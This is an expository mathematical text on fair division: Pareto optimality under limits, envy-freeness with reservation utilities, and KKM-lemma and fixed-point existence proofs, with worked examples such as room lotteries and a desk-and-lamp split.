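Weak PO survives limits, and so does a sequence of approximations to it.

**Suppose that the feasible set is closed and utilities are continuous. If $x^1, x^2, \dots$ are feasible allocations that converge to $x$, each $x^k$ is $\varepsilon_k$-PO, and $\varepsilon_k$ goes to zero, then $x$ is weakly PO.**

The limit $x$ is feasible because the feasible set is closed. Suppose it is not weakly PO. Then some feasible $y$ gives every person more than $x$ does. Let $g > 0$ be the smallest of the gains. By continuity, $u_i(x^k_i) < u_i(x_i) + g/2$ for everyone once $k$ is large, and $\varepsilon_k < g/2$ as well. So for each person

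$$u_i(y_i) \ge u_i(x_i) + g > u_i(x^k_i) + g/2 > u_i(x^k_i) + \varepsilon_k.$$

This contradicts the assumption that $x^k$ is $\varepsilon_k$-PO.

The proof uses continuity only to ensure that, in the limit, no one's utility at $x^k$ exceeds their utility at $x$, so upper semicontinuity is enough. The proof does not need convexity, but it does need the feasible set to be closed. For example, when two people must share strictly less than one unit of a good, ε-PO allocations exist for every ε > 0, but their limits as ε → 0 are not feasible.

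When the feasible set is compact, every sequence of allocations has a convergent subsequence, so the lemma implies that a weakly PO allocation exists if ε-PO allocations exist for every ε > 0. Echenique and colleagues use the lemma this way, and also check that their fairness and minimum-utility conditions hold in the limit.

The lemma also implies that the set of weakly PO allocations is closed, because a weakly PO allocation is ε-PO for every ε > 0. It does not guarantee that the limit $x$ is PO, even if every $x^k$ is. Suppose that $y$ gives Bob more utility than $x$ does and Alice the same. If Alice has slightly more utility at each $x^k$ than at $x$, she also has more than at $y$, so $y$ does not Pareto dominate any $x^k$, although it dominates $x$.

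### Why the total gain can jump

If everyone's utility at $x$ changes by at most δ, the smallest individual gain from each alternative changes by at most δ. So does the largest of these smallest gains, which is the common gain $c(x)$. When utilities are continuous, $c(x)$ therefore varies continuously with $x$, whereas the total gain need not. This gives a second proof of the limit lemma. If $x^k \to x$, $c(x^k) \le \varepsilon_k$ and $\varepsilon_k \to 0$, then $c(x) = 0$.

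The total gain $T(x)$ is a maximum over only those alternatives at which nobody loses, and this set depends on $x$. A tiny change in one person's utility can therefore admit an alternative that was previously excluded. In the cone, the PO profile at $t = 0.1$ is about (0.100, 0.995, 0). A move to the apex would give person 3 a gain of 1 and person 2 a gain of about 0.005, but person 1 would lose 0.1. At $t = 0.01$ person 1 would lose only 0.01, but the total gain is still 0, as it is for every $t > 0$. At $t = 0$ person 1 has nothing to lose, and the total gain jumps to 1. The common gain stays at 0 even at $t = 0$, because person 2 already has the highest possible utility there.

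On a compact feasible set with continuous utilities, the total gain $T$ can jump up at a limit but not down. Suppose $x^k$ converges to $x$ and $y^k$ attains the total gain at $x^k$. Any limit point of the $y^k$ leaves nobody worse off than at $x$, so $T(x)$ is at least as large as any limit point of $T(x^k)$. This makes existence proofs harder, since a sequence of allocations with no waste can converge to a wasteful one.

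The same thing can happen when people simply share out objects. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, study four people who each receive one of the objects $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. They do not judge lotteries by expected utility. A person prefers one lottery to another if a draw from it is more likely to beat a draw from the other than to lose to it. Becker and colleagues construct a sequence of PO assignments with a limit in which

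- persons 1, 2 and 3 each have a one-third chance of $a$ and a one-third chance of $b$, and the remaining third is $c$ for person 1 and $d$ for the other two;
- person 4, who ranks $d$ first and $c$ third, has $c$ with probability 2/3 and $d$ with probability 1/3.

Now let person 1 have an even chance of $a$ or $c$, person 2 have $b$ for certain, person 3 have an even chance of $a$ or $d$, and person 4 have an even chance of $c$ or $d$. Persons 1, 2 and 3 are indifferent to the change. Person 4's new draw beats the old one with probability 1/3 and loses to it with probability 1/6, so person 4 is better off and the limit is not PO. In the sequence, the weight on person 4 shrinks to zero, as the weight on person 3 does in the cone. Becker and colleagues also prove that the weakly PO assignments form a closed set because, as in the limit lemma, a strict preference remains strict after small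 changes in the lotteries.

### Two people

With two people and a compact convex $U$, the PO set is closed. Suppose PO profiles $v^1, v^2, \dots$ converge to a profile $v$ that is not PO.

1. By the limit lemma, $v$ is weakly PO. So some $z$ in $U$ makes one person, say Bob, better off than at $v$ and gives Alice exactly the same as at $v$.
2. No profile in $U$ gives Alice more than $v$ does. If there were one, mixing a little of it into $z$ would make Alice better off than at $v$ and still leave Bob better off too.
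3. So Alice has no more at any $v^k$ than at $z$. Since Bob's utility at $v^k$ approaches his utility at $v$, he has less at $v^k$ than at $z$ once $k$ is large.
4. Moving from such a $v^k$ to $z$ makes Bob better off and does not hurt Alice, so $v^k$ is not PO, which is a contradiction.

With three people, step 2 shows only that somebody is at their maximum. In the cone this is person 2, and persons 1 and 3 can still have opposed interests along the sequence. Step 2 also needs convexity. Suppose the feasible profiles are $(s, 1-s)$ for $s$ from 0 to 1, together with (0, 2). All the profiles with $s > 0$ are PO, but (0, 1), their limit as $s \to 0$, is not.

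### Linear utilities

The PO set is also closed, for any number of people, if utilities are linear and the feasible set is a *polytope*, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Random room assignment meets both conditions, because the tables of chances form a polytope and expected utility is linear in the chances. Echenique and colleagues use the following argument in their proof for linear utilities.

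Suppose that PO allocations $x^k$ converge to $x$, and that a feasible $y$ makes somebody better off than at $x$ and nobody worse off. Adding a small fraction λ of the change $y - x$ to $x^k$ gives $x^k + \lambda(y - x)$. Because utilities are linear, each person's gain from this addition is λ times their gain from $x$ to $y$, so somebody gains and nobody loses.

It remains to check that the new allocation is feasible. If an inequality holds with equality at $x$, moving towards $y$ cannot violate it, and neither can the same move from $x^k$. If an inequality has slack at $x$, it has nearly as much at $x^k$ for large $k$, so a small enough λ does not violate it. Since there are finitely many inequalities, one λ > 0 works for all of them. This contradicts $x^k$ being PO.

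In the cone, raising person 3's utility improves on (0, 1, 0). From a point on the arc with $t > 0$, however, any such increase leads outside $U$, because the weighted sum with weights $(\sin t, \cos t, 1 - \cos t)$ would exceed 1. The curved side is described by infinitely many inequalities, and no positive λ satisfies them all.

Linear utilities do not strengthen the limit lemma. If every allocation in a sequence is the fair coin toss from the two-room example, each is ε-PO for every ε > 0, but the limit is the same coin toss, which is only weakly PO. So it is not enough for the common gains along a sequence to shrink to zero. If the total gains shrink to zero, the limit is PO, because the optimal value of a linear program varies continuously with the constants in its constraints, as long as solutions exist.

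## Fairness together with weak Pareto optimality

Envy-freeness and efficiency are each easy to achieve alone. Giving everyone the same share leaves nobody envious, and maximising a sum of utilities with positive weights gives a PO allocation. Finding one allocation with both properties is harder.

Suppose we are dividing a desk and a lamp between Alice and Bob, and may throw items away. Alice values the desk at 3 and the lamp at 1, and Bob values the desk at 2 and the lamp at 1. The only envy-free deterministic allocation throws both items away, but it is not weakly PO because both people would gain if each received one item. So no deterministic allocation is both envy-free and weakly PO. Cole and Tao (2020), in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations*, note that this conflict can arise with only two people and two items, and prove that there is always a lottery over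 allocations that satisfies both properties.

When two people judge lotteries by expected utility, we can find a lottery that is both envy-free and PO. If nothing goes to waste, Alice's values for her own chances and for Bob's add up to 4, so she is free of envy exactly when her own chances are worth at least 2 to her. Bob's threshold is 1.5. Equal chances meet both thresholds, and an improvement makes neither person worse off, so we can start from equal chances and improve until the lottery is PO without creating envy. For example, Bob can have the lamp for certain and Alice the desk with probability 0.7, which gives her 2.1 and him 1.6.

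With three people, an improvement can create envy. One might then look for the best allocation among the envy-free ones, but it may not be efficient. Suppose there are three sacks of flour and two cans of fuel, all divisible:

- Alice values a sack and a can at 3 each.
- Bob values a sack at 4 and a can at 3.
- Carol values a sack at 1 and has no use for fuel.

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the amounts of flour that Alice, Bob and Carol receive. Carol envies nobody only if $c \ge a$ and $c \ge b$. Adding the conditions for Alice and Bob not to envy each other gives $b \ge a$. If Alice and Bob share all the fuel, the sum of utilities is $9 + 2a + 3b$. Under these conditions, the sum is largest at $a = b = c = 1$, with one can each for Alice and Bob. The utilities are then 6, 7 and 1.

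This allocation is not even weakly Pareto optimal, because everyone gains if Alice gives Bob half a sack for 0.55 of a can and Bob passes 0.05 of a sack on to Carol. But Bob then has 1.45 sacks and Carol has 1.05, so Carol envies him.

Both properties hold if Alice gets both cans and Bob and Carol get 1.5 sacks each. The utilities are then 6, 6 and 1.5, which sum to 13.5 instead of the previous 14. This allocation maximises a weighted sum in which Carol's utility counts four times as much as Alice's or Bob's. Giving everything to Bob also maximises this sum but leaves Alice and Carol envious. An existence proof therefore needs both suitable weights and the right maximiser for them.

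Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, solved a version of this problem with a covering lemma, a result about sets that together cover a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart. He assumed that everyone always wants more and that each weakly PO utility profile comes from only one allocation, and he applied the lemma to the efficient utility profiles. Echenique and colleagues apply it to the welfare weights instead, and replace his second assumption with a small change to the weighted sum.

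### The covering lemma

If three people's welfare weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the possible lists of weights form a triangle. At corner $i$, person $i$ has all the weight. On the side between corners 1 and 2, person 3 has weight zero. With two people the lists form a line segment, and with more than three they form a *simplex*, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

The Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz (KKM) lemma, for the triangle, is as follows.

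**Let $\Lambda_1$, $\Lambda_2$ and $\Lambda_3$ be closed subsets of the triangle. Suppose that every point of the triangle belongs to $\Lambda_i$ for some person $i$ who has positive weight there. Then some point belongs to all three sets.**

Corner 1 must belong to $\Lambda_1$, every point on the side between corners 1 and 2 must belong to $\Lambda_1$ or $\Lambda_2$, and an interior point can belong to any of the three sets. The lemma for $n$ people has $n$ sets and the same condition. For two people, two closed sets cover a segment, and each contains a different end. They must meet, because a segment cannot be split into two disjoint nonempty closed sets.

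Border, in *Fixed point theory*, derives the KKM lemma from Sperner's lemma. If we divide the triangle into small triangles that fit together edge to edge, and label each vertex of the division with the number of a person who has positive weight there, then by Sperner's lemma an odd number of small triangles carry all three labels, so at least one does.

The proof counts the edges that have label 1 at one end and label 2 at the other.

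1. A small triangle with all three labels has one such edge. A triangle with only the labels 1 and 2 has two, and any other triangle has none.
2. If we add up these counts over all small triangles, we count each edge inside the big triangle twice and each edge on its boundary once.
3. On the boundary, such edges lie only on the side between corners 1 and 2, because label 1 or label 2 is missing from each of the other sides. Along this side the labels start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times.
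4. The total is therefore odd, and so is the number of small triangles with all three labels.

To obtain the KKM lemma, we label each vertex with some $i$ for which the vertex belongs to $\Lambda_i$ and person $i$ has positive weight. The covering condition ensures that such an $i$ exists. Sperner's lemma then gives a small triangle with a corner in each of the three sets. We repeat this with finer and finer divisions. Some subsequence of these triangles shrinks to a single point, which belongs to all three sets because they are closed.

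### Reservation utilities and justified envy

Some people have a claim to a minimum utility, for example because they already own something. Echenique and colleagues call this minimum the person's *reservation utility*, which we write as $r_i$. An allocation is individually rational if $u_i(x_i) \ge r_i$ for every person $i$. Reservation utilities can also come from policy, such as a guarantee for disadvantaged children in school admissions.

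Such claims can make envy unavoidable. Suppose Alice and Bob both value room A at 2 and room B at 1, and Bob already owns room A. His reservation utility is 2, so he must keep the room, and Alice envies him. A swap would end her envy but leave Bob below his reservation utility.

Person $i$ has *justified envy* towards person $j$ if $i$ prefers $j$'s share and $j$ could accept $i$'s share:

$$u_i(x_j) > u_i(x_i) \quad\text{and}\quad u_j(x_i) \ge r_j.$$

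Two variants change only the condition on $j$. Envy is *strong* justified envy if $u_j(x_i) > r_j$, and *ε-justified* if $u_j(x_i) > r_j - \varepsilon$. Ruling out ε-justified envy is the most demanding requirement, since it also excludes envy where the swap would leave $j$ slightly below $r_j$. If the reservation utilities are so low that no share could violate them, all envy is justified and the three requirements are the same as ordinary envy-freeness.

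If two people have the same utility function and the same reservation utility, an individually rational allocation without justified envy gives them the same utility. Each could accept the other's share, so any envy between them would be justified.

Equal ownership alone does not prevent envy. Echenique and colleagues give an example in which two people each own one unit of object b. Person 1 values objects a, b and c at 3, 1 and 2, and person 2 at 3, 2 and 1. Three other people like b best. In a PO allocation, person 1 gets c for certain and person 2 gets an even chance of a or c. Person 1 values these chances at 2.5 and his own share at 2, so he envies person 2. But person 1's share would be worth only 1 to person 2, who could get 2 by keeping object b. The envy is therefore unjustified, although person 1 may be tempted to report person 2's preferences as his own.

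The main theorem assumes that utilities are continuous, concave and increasing in every good, and that some individually rational allocation exists. It has three parts.

| | Efficiency | Participation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, for every ε > 0 | ε-PO | $u_i(x_i) \ge r_i - \varepsilon$ for everyone | no ε-justified envy |
| Part 2 | weak PO | individually rational | no strong justified envy |
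| Part 3, linear utilities | PO | individually rational | no strong justified envy |

The covering lemma gives part 1, and a limit gives part 2. Part 3 needs a separate proof that uses market prices.

### One allocation for each list of weights

Fix ε > 0 and consider the feasible allocations that give everyone at least $r_i - \varepsilon$. This set is compact, and it is convex because the utilities are concave. For each list of weights $w$, let $x(w)$ be the allocation in this set that maximises

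$$\sum_i w_i u_i(x_i) \;-\; \delta \sum_i \lVert x_i - \mathbf{1} \rVert.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the share with one unit of every good, the double bars denote distance, and $\delta > 0$ is small enough that the whole penalty stays below $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the penalty in three ways.

- It makes the maximiser unique. If there were two maximisers, the allocation halfway between them would have at least the same weighted sum of utilities and, by strict convexity, a smaller penalty.
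- It makes $x(w)$ vary continuously with $w$. If the weights $w^k$ converge to $w$, any limit point of the allocations $x(w^k)$ is a maximiser at $w$, and there is only one.
- It treats everybody's share alike, so it does not change when people exchange shares.

The penalty may not be strictly convex, because distance to a fixed point is not strictly convex along lines through that point. If two people share one unit of a single good, for example, the distances add up to $(1-x_1) + (1-x_2) = 1$ for every split, so the penalty does not select one. Squaring the distances fixes this and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. The plain distance is enough when there are at least two goods and each person's amounts must add up to 1, as in the two-room example.

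The allocation $x(w)$ is ε-PO. Suppose some feasible $y$ gave every person over ε more than $x(w)$ does. Then $y$ would also meet the participation conditions, and its weighted sum would be larger by more than ε, because the weights sum to 1. The penalty at $y$ is below ε, so $y$ would have a larger penalized sum than $x(w)$, a contradiction.

### Weights that leave nobody with justified envy

Let $\Lambda_i$ be the set of weight lists at which person $i$ has no ε-justified envy at $x(w)$. To apply the KKM lemma, we need to show that these sets are closed and that they cover the simplex in the required way.

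Each set $\Lambda_i$ is closed because its complement in the simplex, the set of weights at which person $i$ has ε-justified envy, is open. Such envy consists of two strict inequalities. If both hold at $x(w)$, they also hold at $x(w')$ for all nearby weights $w'$, since the utilities and $x(w)$ are continuous.

The covering condition requires somebody with positive weight to have no ε-justified envy at $x(w)$. Suppose instead that everybody with positive weight has such envy.

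1. If person $i$ has positive weight and ε-justified envy towards a person $j$ with weight zero, let them swap shares. Person $j$ still gets more than $r_j - \varepsilon$, so the new allocation meets the participation conditions. Person $i$'s gain raises the weighted sum, $j$'s loss does not count, and the penalty stays the same. So $x(w)$ was not the maximiser.
2. Otherwise, everybody with positive weight envies somebody else with positive weight. Start with one of them, move to the person they envy, then to the person whom that person envies, and so on. There are finitely many people, so this path eventually returns to someone already on it and forms a cycle. Give each person in the cycle the share they envy. All of them gain, and again the weighted sum rises while the penalty stays the same.

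Both cases contradict the choice of $x(w)$. By the KKM lemma, some list of weights therefore belongs to every $\Lambda_i$. Nobody has ε-justified envy at the corresponding allocation, which proves part 1.

The idea behind the second step goes back to Varian. At a corner, the person with all the weight can't have ε-justified envy, because a swap would raise the only utility with positive weight.

### What the limit loses

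By compactness, some subsequence of the allocations from part 1 converges to a feasible allocation $x^*$ as ε goes to zero. The participation conditions hold exactly at $x^*$, which is weakly PO by the limit lemma. If somebody had strong justified envy at $x^*$, both strict inequalities would also hold at nearby allocations in the subsequence, which part 1 rules out.

Fairness also becomes weaker in the limit. A person may still envy someone else if a swap would leave the envied person exactly at their reservation utility. Near $x^*$, the same swap could leave the envied person more than ε below that utility, so part 1 does not exclude this case.

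Proving part 2 alone does not require the slack in the participation conditions. One can require exact individual rationality and let $\Lambda_i$ contain the weights at which person $i$ has no *strong* justified envy. These sets are also closed, because strong justified envy also consists of two strict inequalities. The swap in step 1 leaves $j$ above $r_j$. For every ε this gives an ε-PO allocation that is exactly individually rational and has no strong justified envy. Efficiency remains approximate because of the penalty.

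The two-room example shows how much efficiency can disappear. With $p$ as Alice's chance of room A, her utility is 1 and Bob's is $2-p$. Set the reservation utilities to zero, so that all envy is justified. If Bob's weight is $w$ and Alice's is $1-w$, the penalised sum is

$$(1-w) + w(2-p) - 2\delta\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

At $w = 0$ the utility part is 1 for every $p$, so the maximiser is the $p$ with the smallest penalty, which is $p = 1/2$, the fair coin toss. When $w$ is positive, Bob's utility moves the maximiser towards 0. At $p = 0$, a small increase in $p$ lowers the utility part by $w$ per unit of $p$ and the penalty by $2\delta$ per unit, so the maximiser is $p = 0$ exactly when $w \ge 2\delta$.

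| Bob's weight | Alice's chance of room A | Bob's utility | What Bob could still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| δ | about 0.31 | about 1.69 | about 0.31 |
| 2δ or more | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All these lotteries are envy-free, so every weight from 0 to 1 belongs to both $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. The KKM lemma guarantees a common point but does not determine which one. If we choose $w = 0$ for every ε, every lottery and the limit are the coin toss, which wastes half a unit of Bob's utility. If we choose any fixed positive $w$, the maximiser is $p = 0$ once δ is small enough, and the limit is PO.

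In general, if a feasible $y$ leaves nobody worse off than at $x(w)$, the weighted gains from moving to $y$ add up to less than $\varepsilon$. So person $i$ gains less than $\varepsilon / w_i$, but this bound does not tend to zero if $w_i$ shrinks as fast as $\varepsilon$. If all the weights converge to positive limits, $x^*$ is PO, because it maximises the sum weighted by those limits among all individually rational allocations.

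Requiring every weight to be at least some small η > 0 would exclude vanishing weights, but the covering argument could then fail. In step 1, $j$'s loss from the swap does not count because $j$ has weight zero. If $j$ has weight η instead, the loss counts and may outweigh $i$'s gain when that gain is very small. Everybody with a weight above η might then have justified envy, in which case the KKM lemma no longer applies.

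### Quotas and longer exchanges

Schools and universities often restrict who can receive what. A student may have to take between one and three mathematics courses, or a school may reserve a range of places for each group of children. Echenique and colleagues extend parts 1 and 2 to any closed and convex set of allowed allocations that contains an individually rational one. Because a swap between two people may now break a rule, they define two people as being of *equal type* if exchanging their shares never turns an allowed allocation into a forbidden one, and they rule out justified envy only between people of equal type. The same proof works because it exchanges shares only within a type.

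If a rule treats everyone alike, everyone has the same type and the fairness condition applies to every pair of people. A cap on the number of doctors in a region, regardless of who they are, is such a rule. If a school has a quota for each group of children, the condition applies only to pairs within the same group.

Exchanges among more than two people can also remedy envy. Suppose Alice envies Bob, Bob envies Carol, and Carol does not envy Alice but could accept Alice's share without falling below her own reservation utility. If Alice takes Bob's share, Bob takes Carol's and Carol takes Alice's, then Alice and Bob gain and Carol still gets at least her reservation utility. Echenique and colleagues show that all three parts of the theorem still hold if Alice's envy also counts as justified when such a chain exists. The covering argument changes little. If the last person in a chain has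 weight zero, carrying out the exchange raises the weighted sum. If the last person always has positive weight, the chains form a cycle in which everybody gains.

For school admissions, they propose starting with a lottery that gives each child some chance of a place at each school. The lottery might favour the neighbourhood school, or guarantee minority children a chance at the most popular schools. Each child's reservation utility is the expected utility of these initial chances. A child with a guaranteed place at the neighbourhood school can keep it whatever other families do, whereas the value of a priority at a school depends on other children's choices and priorities. The final allocation takes preferences into account. If the school also has group quotas, the theorem guarantees only weak PO, because the extension covers parts 1 and 2.

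The KKM lemma also works with indivisible goods. Cookson, Shah and Verma combine it with welfare weights to find efficient allocations in which everyone gets nearly the same number of goods and any envy disappears once one good is removed from the envied share.

### Lotteries over a compact set of allocations

Vakarova uses the same method for much larger sets of allocations, without reservation utilities. The definite allocations can form any compact set in a metric space, even an infinite one. People receive lotteries over this set, and each person has a continuous, concave utility function that depends only on their own chances. This covers expected utility, as well as a cautious person who considers several possible utility functions and judges each lottery by the lowest expected utility among them.

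The set must also be *permutation-invariant*, meaning that if two people exchange their shares in a feasible allocation, the result must be feasible. Without this condition, the exchanges in the covering argument may be impossible. Vakarova illustrates this with an economy from a 1974 paper by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. One person produces 1 unit of output in a full day's work and another produces 0.1. The productive person can work all day while the other rests, and each can consume half a unit. If they exchanged places, there would be only 0.1 units to share.

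The proof requires a penalty that is continuous, strictly convex and unchanged when people swap what they receive. Such a function is easy to write down for finitely many goods. For lotteries over a general compact metric space, Vakarova relies on a theorem that a compact convex set has a continuous, strictly convex function exactly when it is metrizable. She applies this function to each person's probabilities and adds up the results. She then uses Sperner's lemma directly, labelling each list of weights with a person who has positive weight and envies nobody, and obtains a weakly PO and envy-free lottery.

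Her applications include several problems with infinitely many possible allocations.

**Airport slots.** Airlines receive 15-minute slots for take-off and landing at several airports, in a schedule that never ends. The set of schedules is compact if the distance between two schedules gives little weight to differences far in the future. Utilities must be continuous with respect to this distance, so the theorem does not cover an airline that cares only about the distant future. Vakarova's model also gives all airlines the same limit on fleet size. If the feasible set reflected different fleet sizes, such as ten aircraft and five hundred, airlines could not always exchange schedules, so the set would not be permutation-invariant.

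Each delivery order has characteristics such as weight, volume and location, which can vary continuously, but a driver must take a whole order or none of it. Each driver can take only a limited number of orders. In the model, two orders with nearly the same characteristics are nearly the same good, which keeps the set of allocations compact.

When land is divided, a person may value a single spot, such as a well, so every definite division may cause envy. Vakarova shows that a lottery over finitely many divisions is enough to avoid it. For example, suppose Alice should have a 0.5 chance of the well and a 0.2 chance of the field around it, and Bob should have the remaining chances. The lottery then gives Alice both with probability 0.2, gives her only the well with probability 0.3, and gives Bob everything with probability 0.5. If nobody values any single point, some definite division gives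 everyone the same utility as the lottery and leaves nobody envious.

### One list of weights for every penalty

Vakarova's key lemma is that for every penalty size δ > 0, some list of weights makes the penalised maximiser envy-free. She adds that this list "is independent of δ" and uses the same weights as δ goes to zero. But she fixes δ before labelling any weights in the proof, so the proof only gives a list for each δ separately. The claim that one list works for every δ is false in general.

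The desk and the lamp give a counterexample. Alice values the desk at 3 and the lamp at 1, and Bob values the desk at 2 and the lamp at 1. Let the penalty be δ times the sum, over both people and all possible shares (nothing, the desk, the lamp or both), of the squared probability that the person receives the share. Let Alice's weight be $w$ and Bob's $1-w$.

For small δ and $w$ near 0.4, the penalised maximiser gives Bob the lamp for certain and Alice the desk with probability

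$$t = \frac12 + \frac{5w - 2}{8\delta},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Alice does not envy Bob if $3t \ge 3(1-t) + 1$, or $t \ge 2/3$. Bob does not envy Alice if $2(1-t) + 1 \ge 2t$, or $t \le 3/4$. So the maximiser is envy-free exactly when

$$0.4 + \frac{4\delta}{15} \;\le\; w \;\le\; 0.4 + \frac{2\delta}{5}.$$

For δ = 0.03, this means weights between 0.408 and 0.412, and for δ = 0.003, weights between 0.4008 and 0.4012. As δ shrinks, the interval approaches 0.4 but never contains it.

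No fixed weight works for all δ, as we can see by holding $w$ constant and making δ very small:

- If $w < 0.4$, Bob gets both things and Alice envies him.
- If $w = 0.4$, Alice gets the desk with probability 1/2. Her chances are worth 1.5 to her and Bob's are worth 2.5, so she envies him.
- If $0.4 < w < 0.5$, Alice gets the desk for certain and Bob gets only the lamp, so he envies her.
- If $w \ge 0.5$, Alice gets the desk for certain and at least an even chance of the lamp, and Bob envies her.

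The theorem still holds, because the proof does not need a common list of weights. Let $\delta_k$ be penalty sizes that go to zero, and for each $k$ choose weights $w^k$ for which the maximiser $q^k$ is envy-free. Along some subsequence the lotteries $q^k$ converge to a lottery $q^*$. Each $q^k$ is $\varepsilon_k$-PO for some $\varepsilon_k$ that goes to zero, so $q^*$ is weakly PO by the limit lemma. It is also envy-free, because any envy at $q^*$ would appear at $q^k$ for large $k$. Along a further subsequence the weights converge to some $w^*$, and $q^*$ maximises the weighted sum for $w^*$ because the penalty vanishes in the limit.

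In the desk-and-lamp example, the weights converge to $w^* = 0.4$, and the limiting lottery gives Alice the desk with probability between 2/3 and 3/4. This lottery is envy-free, and it is PO because both limiting weights are positive. Setting the weight to 0.4 first and then shrinking the penalty would instead give the lottery with $t = 1/2$, which leaves Alice envious.

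## Fairness together with strong Pareto optimality

The covering argument proves only weak Pareto optimality because someone's welfare weight may shrink to zero, and a gain to a person with zero weight does not change the weighted sum. If people judge lotteries over finitely many allocations by expected utility, strong Pareto optimality is attainable. One can keep every weight above a positive floor, keep the allocation exactly PO and let the envy shrink to zero, or add a small amount of an artificial good that everyone wants and let that amount shrink to zero.

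### A floor under the welfare weights

A floor can break the covering argument because one person's gain from an exchange may be tiny compared with the other's loss. Cole and Tao avoid this by working with a finite list of definite allocations. Only finitely many exchanges are then possible, so no gain can be arbitrarily small relative to the loss.

**Suppose there are finitely many definite allocations, and exchanging two people's shares always turns an allowed allocation into an allowed one. Then some lottery is both PO and envy-free.**

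People can value bundles in any way, so a left shoe may be worthless without the right one.

Let $\rho$ be half the smallest ratio of $i$'s gain to $h$'s loss from exchanging shares, taken over all definite allocations and all pairs in which $i$ envies $h$ and $h$ would lose from the exchange. If there are no such cases, let $\rho = 1/2$. Otherwise, after the exchange $h$ envies $i$ and the ratio is inverted, so the smallest ratio is at most 1 and $\rho$ is at most 1/2. With $n$ people, let the floor $\eta$ be less than $\rho^n/n$.

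If $h$'s weight is at most $\rho$ times $i$'s, then $i$ does not envy $h$ at any lottery that maximises the weighted sum. Such a lottery mixes only definite allocations that maximise the sum themselves. If $i$ envied $h$ in one of them, an exchange would bring $i$ at least $2\rho$ times what $h$ might lose. Since $i$'s weight is at least $1/\rho$ times $h$'s, the exchange would raise the sum, which is impossible because the sum is already at its maximum.

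Cole and Tao then define a map on pairs of a lottery and a list of weights. The weights add up to 1 and none is below $\eta$. The map returns all the lotteries that maximise the weighted sum for these weights, together with one adjusted list of weights. Let $o_i$ be $i$'s value for their own chances and $b_i$ their value for the best chances that anyone has, with utilities scaled to lie between 1 and 2. The adjustment changes $w_i$ to

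$$w_i + \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j} - \frac{o_i}{\sum_j o_j}$$

and then moves to the closest list that respects the floor.

By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, if a map with a closed graph assigns to each point of a compact convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. Here the maximising lotteries form a convex set, and a limit of maximisers is a maximiser for the limiting weights, so the theorem gives a lottery that maximises the weighted sum for weights that the adjustment leaves unchanged. These weights are all positive, so the lottery is PO.

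It is also envy-free. Suppose somebody envied somebody else.

1. Draw an arrow from each person to everyone they envy. The arrows form no cycle, because the people on a cycle could pass their shares along it and all gain.
2. Somebody has a weight of at least $1/n$. Divide the range from $\rho^n/n$ to $1/n$ into $n$ intervals, the lower end of each being $\rho$ times the upper end. At most $n-1$ people have weights in this range, so one interval is empty. Nobody above the empty interval envies anybody below it.
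3. Since there are no cycles, somebody above the interval envies nobody else above it, and so envies nobody at all. This person's weight exceeds $\eta$.
4. For this person $b_i = o_i$, but the sum of all the $b_j$ exceeds the sum of all the $o_j$, so the adjustment lowers their weight. Moving to the closest list that respects the floor cannot undo this, because it raises a weight only if the weight has fallen below the floor. The weights therefore change, a contradiction.

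Suppose that Alice values rooms A and B at 2 and 1, and Bob values them at 1.5 and 1. Whoever has room B envies the other. If Alice has room B and they swap, she gains 1 and Bob loses 0.5, a ratio of 2. If Bob has room B and they swap, he gains 0.5 and Alice loses 1, a ratio of 0.5. So $\rho = 0.25$, and the floor must be below $0.25^2/2 = 0.03125$.

If Alice gets room A with probability $p$, her utility is $1+p$ and Bob's is $1.5 - 0.5p$. Every $p$ is Pareto optimal, but only $p = 1/2$ is envy-free, because both want room A. The weighted sum of their utilities is the same for every $p$ when Alice's weight is half of Bob's, so the weights (1/3, 2/3) support the fair coin toss. Both weights are well above the lower bound.

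Applying the map repeatedly does not find this point. Starting from equal weights, the maximiser gives Alice room A, and the adjustment lowers her weight to about 0.405 and then to 0.310. The maximiser now gives Bob room A, and Alice's weight rises to 0.481. Her weight keeps crossing 1/3 without reaching it.

In the original two-room example, where Alice values both rooms at 1 and Bob values them at 2 and 1, the weighted sum is $w_A + w_B(2-p)$. Any positive floor on the weights, however small, makes $w_B$ positive, so the only maximiser is $p = 0$. The covering argument allows Bob's weight to be zero, so it could also end at the wasteful coin toss.

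Finding a lottery of this kind can be hard even when one exists. Cole and Tao consider two people who each know only their own utilities, and for whom an additional item is worth less the more they already have. To find such a lottery for $m$ items, the two must exchange on the order of $2^{m/2}$ bits in the worst case, which is about a billion bits for 60 items.

### Exact efficiency with a little envy

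A finite list is unnecessary if one ignores envy below some threshold ε, because the gains that matter are at least ε. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) uses this idea and removes the threshold at the end.

The model has finitely many types of people and a finite menu of bundles. Each bundle uses fixed amounts of some resources, whoever receives it, and an allocation must use exactly the available supply. The lotteries are over whole allocations, because chances that look feasible for each person separately may be impossible to provide together. Suppose two students share rooms A and B for two years. One has an even chance of A in both years or B in both years, and the other has an even chance of A then B or B then A. On average, each room has one occupant each year. But if the first student stays in one room, the second has to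 stay in the other, so no lottery over allocations produces these chances.

**If some allocation uses up the supply exactly, there is an envy-free lottery that gives people of the same type the same chances and maximises a weighted sum of utilities with strictly positive weights.**

Because the weights are positive, the lottery is PO. Cole and Tao's theorem also covers the finite case, since exchanging two bundles leaves the total use of resources unchanged. The newer theorem also covers a *large economy*, in which each type makes up a fraction of a continuous population.

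For the proof, take one person of each of $n$ types and let all utilities lie between 0 and $M$. Choose ε between 0 and $M$ and a floor

$$\eta < \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{M}\right)^{n-1}.$$

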